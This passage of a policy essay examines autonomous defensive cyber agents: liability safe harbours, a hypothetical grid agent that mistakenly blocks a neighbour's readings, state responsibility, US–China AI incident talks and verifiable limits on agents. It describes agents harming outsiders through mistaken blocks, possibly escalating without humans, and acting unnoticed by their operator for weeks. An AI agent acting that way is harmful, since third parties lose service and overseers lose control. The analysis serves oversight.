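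| Safe harbour | The wholesaler missed a listed condition | Meet the list and stop there | Victims of a compliant deployer bear the loss |

A safe harbour would work better if it limited how many outsiders an agent may cut off without approval and included a way to compensate people harmed even when the deployer was careful. Without the limit, a deployer could authorise almost anything and still qualify.

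Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, on which Kang and colleagues partly modelled their safe harbour, offers a way to do the second. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar rule for defensive agents, the wholesaler's insurer would pay the pharmacies promptly and then argue with the vendor over liability for the model update. The insurer has the money and expertise to pursue that dispute, and it could charge more to cover an agent with broad permissions and no rehearsed rollback.

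Insurers would find it harder to price cover for defensive agents' mistakes than car insurance, because car accidents mostly happen one at a time, while a faulty update to a widely used model could cause thousands of wrongful blocks in the same hour. Insurers would probably cap what they paid for any single event, and a government would have to decide whether to cover losses above the cap. Liability caps in vendors' contracts could also prevent insurers from recovering much from the company at fault, unless the law limited how far those caps applied to harm to third parties.

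## Can states oversee contests that cross borders?

An agent that protects one country's power grid can disrupt a neighbouring country's grid. Yazdinejad and colleagues imagine an agent that detects apparently hostile commands to the relays protecting its power lines. Within milliseconds, it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It stays within its autonomy envelope and operates no physical switches. Suppose the blocked addresses carry readings from a power line shared with the neighbouring country. The control room there can no longer monitor part of its grid, and its government has to work out whether this was an accident or an attack.

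Human operators have caused something similar to this invented scenario. On 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a power line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. It had brought the switch-off forward by about three hours and told neighbouring operators late. Other lines took over the load. E.ON's staff didn't know that the operator at the far end of one of these lines had set its protection equipment to a lower limit than theirs. Half an hour later they made a hurried change to relieve that line, but the change overloaded it. Europe's grid split into three parts in under half a minute, and more than 15 million households lost power, some as far away as Spain.

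In 2006, nobody suspected an attack, and the operators knew whom to phone. Two governments that distrust each other would have a harder time, especially if an AI agent had acted and no human could yet explain why.

### When is a state responsible?

Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations. If a ministry or the army ran the grid agent, the block would count as the state's conduct even if nobody had ordered it. States are responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, and they are unlikely to get more leniency for software that does the same.

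Many grid operators are companies, though, and companies' conduct usually isn't the state's. The best-known guide to how these rules apply online is the Tallinn Manual, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Its second edition, from 2017, has 154 rules and binds nobody. It largely follows the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which a company's conduct counts as the state's in three main situations:

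- the law gave the company governmental powers and it was using them
- the state instructed, directed or controlled what the company did
- the state later adopted the conduct as its own

Owning the company does not by itself make a government responsible for the harm its defensive agent does abroad. A regulator's approval of the agent's envelope probably doesn't either, because approving general limits falls well short of directing a particular block. The government could be responsible if it ordered operators to block certain traffic or ran the agent itself, as it might in the national part of Britain's Cyber Shield. A government that takes closer control of defensive agents also becomes more responsible for the harm they do.

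Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that autonomous defence undermines this system because sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. That seems too strong. Attribution depends on the actor's connection to the state, and the general rules don't require intent, though some specific prohibitions do. The larger gap, which they identify when discussing the UN, is that private companies will run most defensive agents.

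### Which rule did the block break?

States disagree about what they owe one another online. France has stated publicly that another state can violate French sovereignty by causing effects on French territory by digital means. Britain holds that sovereignty does not create a separate rule for cyber operations, so only narrower prohibitions apply, such as the ban on coercing another state in its own affairs. If a government's grid agent accidentally disrupted systems in France, France could reasonably call this a violation. Under the British view it probably wouldn't be one, since the agent was not trying to coerce anybody.

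Even on the French view, the agent's owner has a good defence, because a state may generally control traffic on its own networks unless a treaty limits that freedom. One treaty that comes close to the grid case is the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which lets governments suspend international communications but requires them to notify other members immediately. That duty doesn't cover a private operator's agent, but governments have at least accepted that people on the other end should be told about a block.

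The neighbour could instead complain that the first state let a company on its territory cause harm. Under the Tallinn Manual's due diligence rule, a state must take feasible steps to end a cyber operation from its territory if it knows or should know about the operation, and if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious consequences. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept that this duty is binding, and the EU's members jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. Britain considers that there is too little state practice to establish a binding rule for cyberspace, and the US has taken a similar position.

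Most of the Tallinn experts also rejected a general duty to prevent such operations in advance. If the agent lifted its block after four minutes, the government might learn of it too late to stop it. But the government could not claim ignorance if the operator kept the same settings and the agent did it again. Due diligence is therefore more useful against a repeated fault than against a first accident, at least among the states that accept it.

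If the neighbour has suffered a violation, it may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop. If it targets the wrong state, it commits a violation itself. It can also plead necessity without proving who caused the danger, but the danger must be grave and imminent, and there must be no other way to protect an essential interest. Japan may rely on necessity when officials disable machines abroad under the supervision of its new commission. A defensive agent could check whether an attack was still running, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether diplomacy or a phone call might work.

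### What the UN has agreed

In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. Under the norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. If an attack on such infrastructure comes from their territory, they should respond to requests for help.

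These norms clearly cover a government that sends an agent to shut down a foreign hospital. They fit the grid scenario badly, because the operator did not intend any damage and was trying to stop an attack. The norm on requests for help comes closest, since the neighbour could ask the first government to get the block lifted, but it refers to malicious activity and the agent's block was a mistake.

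A working group open to all UN members discussed the norms from 2021 until July 2025. Its final report listed AI among the technologies that could worsen cyber threats, and the group agreed to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The group planned an organisational meeting by March 2026, yearly sessions of the full membership, and two smaller groups, one on specific problems and one on helping countries build their defences. Much of the first year was therefore set aside for organising, and the mechanism appears to have agreed nothing specific on autonomous agents so far. It decides by consensus, so any large cyber power can block a new commitment.

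Yazdinejad and colleagues found in July 2026 that UN discussions addressed the responsibility of states but had not dealt with autonomous defensive behaviour. They found similar gaps in the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI and in the AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both set out values such as transparency and accountability, but neither specifies what an agent may do in the milliseconds before anyone can review its actions. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest that the G7 set expectations, the OECD work out how to test agents, and the UN adapt its norms to privately run defences. This division of labour is sensible among allies, but China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

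### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have therefore also talked directly, holding their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

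After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for SI incidents, and another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an AI Dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and an exchange "in November 2026". The passages differ only in the name and, slightly, in the timing.

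Neither passage defines an incident or explains who will answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the best reason for the channel. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he found it unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

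Negotiators seem to have known what was missing. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists possible topics for November, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to do so.

Whether the grid scenario counts as an incident depends on the definition. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would not cover the grid agent, which did not enter anyone's system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack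 that shuts down a hospital. Under that test, the grid block would probably count only if it caused a power cut.

Triolo added that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials on the channel may have nothing to pass on. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took eight weeks to discover what its own agent had done, and a hotline would have gone unused during that time.

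#### What happened in November

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the channel would let the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

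The next day Bessent said the two countries had also agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His wording is also vague. A general who releases an agent for a three-month campaign has been involved in launching it, and neither government has publicly explained whether breaking into a foreign network is a "major" operation.

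UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had set the formal exchange, a separate event, for 27 November, after a first round in September led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the exchange took place or whether the incident channel is in use.

### What states could promise one another

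Yazdinejad and colleagues want operators to notify neighbours whose systems their agents affect. The agent could send the notice automatically, listing the addresses it has blocked, when the block will expire and whom to call. It should sign the notice cryptographically, because an attacker could otherwise forge one to pass off an attack as a mistake. In 2006, half an hour passed between the first switching and the collapse, so an early warning could have helped, but nobody had time to read one after the collapse began.

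Notice therefore works best alongside limits agreed beforehand. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a common vocabulary and shared standards for autonomy envelopes and logs. Two grid operators might agree, for example, that neither's agent will block readings from a shared line for more than 60 seconds without a phone call. They would have to exchange only the few settings that can hurt the other side, which is the kind of information E.ON's staff lacked, and could keep private how their agents detect intruders.

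An EU code adopted in 2024 already sets common cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows and requires important operators to report serious attacks to national authorities within four hours. Neighbouring states could use this framework for an agreement on AI agents, but four hours is far too long for the grid scenario, and the reporting duty doesn't cover mistaken defensive actions.

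Other proposals would restrict states themselves. Some researchers want governments to promise never to use autonomous agents against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems. They also want only a president or minister to be able to approve high-risk operations. In armed conflict, states already have to distinguish military from civilian targets and take precautions to protect civilians. Using an agent that couldn't reliably tell a military network from a hospital's would be unlawful wherever it might reach both.

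States could also adapt the weapons reviews required by a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law before they use it. Agents designed to cause damage may well fall under this duty. The US has not joined the protocol, but its military reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. States would have to repeat the review of an agent after major updates, since a new model could choose targets differently.

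### Software is hard to inspect

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors and satellites can count, such as missiles and launchers. An AI agent takes up no visible space, and its owner can copy it to another server in minutes or install a different version after the inspectors leave. The same model can switch from defending a network to attacking one when given new instructions and permissions. Inspection could also destroy an offensive agent's value, because the other side would learn which flaws it exploits and fix them.

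Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem. Before deploying an agent, a state could give a neutral body a fingerprint of its written limits:

fingerprint = H(autonomy envelope, secret random number)

H is the same kind of hash function that protects a tamper-evident log. The random number prevents others from guessing likely envelopes and checking each guess against the fingerprint. After an incident, the state reveals the envelope and the number, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches the original, the state did not rewrite the limits after the incident. The method can't show that the agent obeyed those limits, or that the state had no second agent with looser ones.

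### Attackers can be hard to identify

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping group Maersk, and disrupted a hospital system in Pennsylvania. The US and Britain did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. Their intelligence agencies may have known who was responsible much earlier, but other governments had to wait for an accusation they could assess. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated code from North Korean hackers, but the US and Britain later attributed it to Russia.

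Proving that an agent acted autonomously is even harder. A hospital whose records disappear can't easily tell whether a person or a model chose it as a target. If a ban applied only to autonomous attacks, any accused state could simply claim that a human approved the operation. A better rule would prohibit attacks on hospitals by any method and treat autonomy as a reason for extra caution.

Misidentification is most dangerous when the response is also automatic, because the two grids' agents could escalate before either government knew there was a dispute.

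### States want these agents

President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use the full range of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations. It also calls for rapid adoption of AI agents to expand network defence and the disruption of hostile networks. The strategy puts more emphasis on using agents than on limiting them. Trump said in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that "we have to be careful".

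Dotterrer and colleagues, US Army Cyber Institute researchers writing in a personal capacity, assume that agents will soon be part of daily offensive and defensive operations. They take the risks seriously but aim to adopt agents responsibly "without ceding the advantages". China has similar incentives. Its military wants AI to speed up decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA.

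Competition also hinders the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. On his return, Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. This probably reinforced the suspicions of Chinese officials who already saw proposals for limits as a trap. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

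European governments have put more weight on protection. Csernatoni and Pawlak urge the EU to invest in its own AI defences and rely less on American models, and they think it has years rather than decades to adapt. Since 2019 the EU has been able to sanction people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks, but its members must first identify the attacker and then all agree to the sanctions. Europe isn't neutral either, since France published a doctrine for offensive cyber operations in 2019 and several of its neighbours also have offensive cyber forces.

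### Which measures work without inspection

| Measure | What another state can check | Does it work without inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to affected neighbours | Whether a notice arrived, when, and whether it fits the disruption | Yes, for accidents |
| Common log formats | Whether both sides' records agree, if they share them | Mostly, between operators willing to cooperate |
| Shared limits on agents | Breaches that affect its own systems | Partly |
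| Ban on attacking hospitals | Damage, and whether a state helps when asked | Partly |
| Ban on attacking nuclear command systems | Only intrusions that it detects | Partly, because both sides fear a mistake |
| Ban on autonomous methods | Almost nothing | No |
| Political approval of risky operations | Almost nothing | It helps control at home but reassures nobody else |

Notice of accidents is the most promising measure because an honest operator benefits from sending it. A government whose agent has caused an accident wants its neighbour to know that it wasn't an attack. Suppose a country suffers 50 unexplained disruptions a year, of which 5 are hostile. If neighbours promptly explain 40 of the 45 accidents, investigators can concentrate on the other 10 disruptions. Five of those would still be accidents, so a missing notice shouldn't count as proof of an attack. A hostile state could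 also report a deliberate disruption as an accident, so the neighbour should still ask for the logs.

The ban on attacking nuclear command systems depends on a different kind of self-interest. No government could easily verify compliance, but each has reason to fear that an agent will accidentally damage an opponent's warning systems and make the opponent think a nuclear strike has begun. Governments will still be tempted to spy on those systems, and spying is hard to tell apart from sabotage until the damage is done. The ban would be safer if it kept autonomous agents out altogether, whatever their mission. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Carrying that news is probably the most valuable use of the US-China channel.

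Criminals carry out many of the attacks on hospitals, so a promise by states not to attack hospitals covers only part of the danger. Other governments can observe whether a state acts when a hospital abroad asks for help against a gang on that state's territory. States are already expected to do this under the UN norms. A deadline for answering such requests would make it easier to see which states were ignoring them.

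Political approval is worth having even though outsiders can't check it. A minister can't review each of the thousands of steps an agent takes, but can decide which networks it may enter, how long it may run and what it must do if it loses contact with its operators. The US moved away from political approval in 2018, when Trump gave the military more freedom to approve its own cyber operations. Speed was a large part of the argument for that change, and agents will make the argument stronger.

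Grid operators have less reason to wait for their governments, because two companies that share a power line can add notices, time limits and a phone number to call to the contract that already governs it. They can also rehearse together how they would respond to a mistaken block, before an agent causes one.
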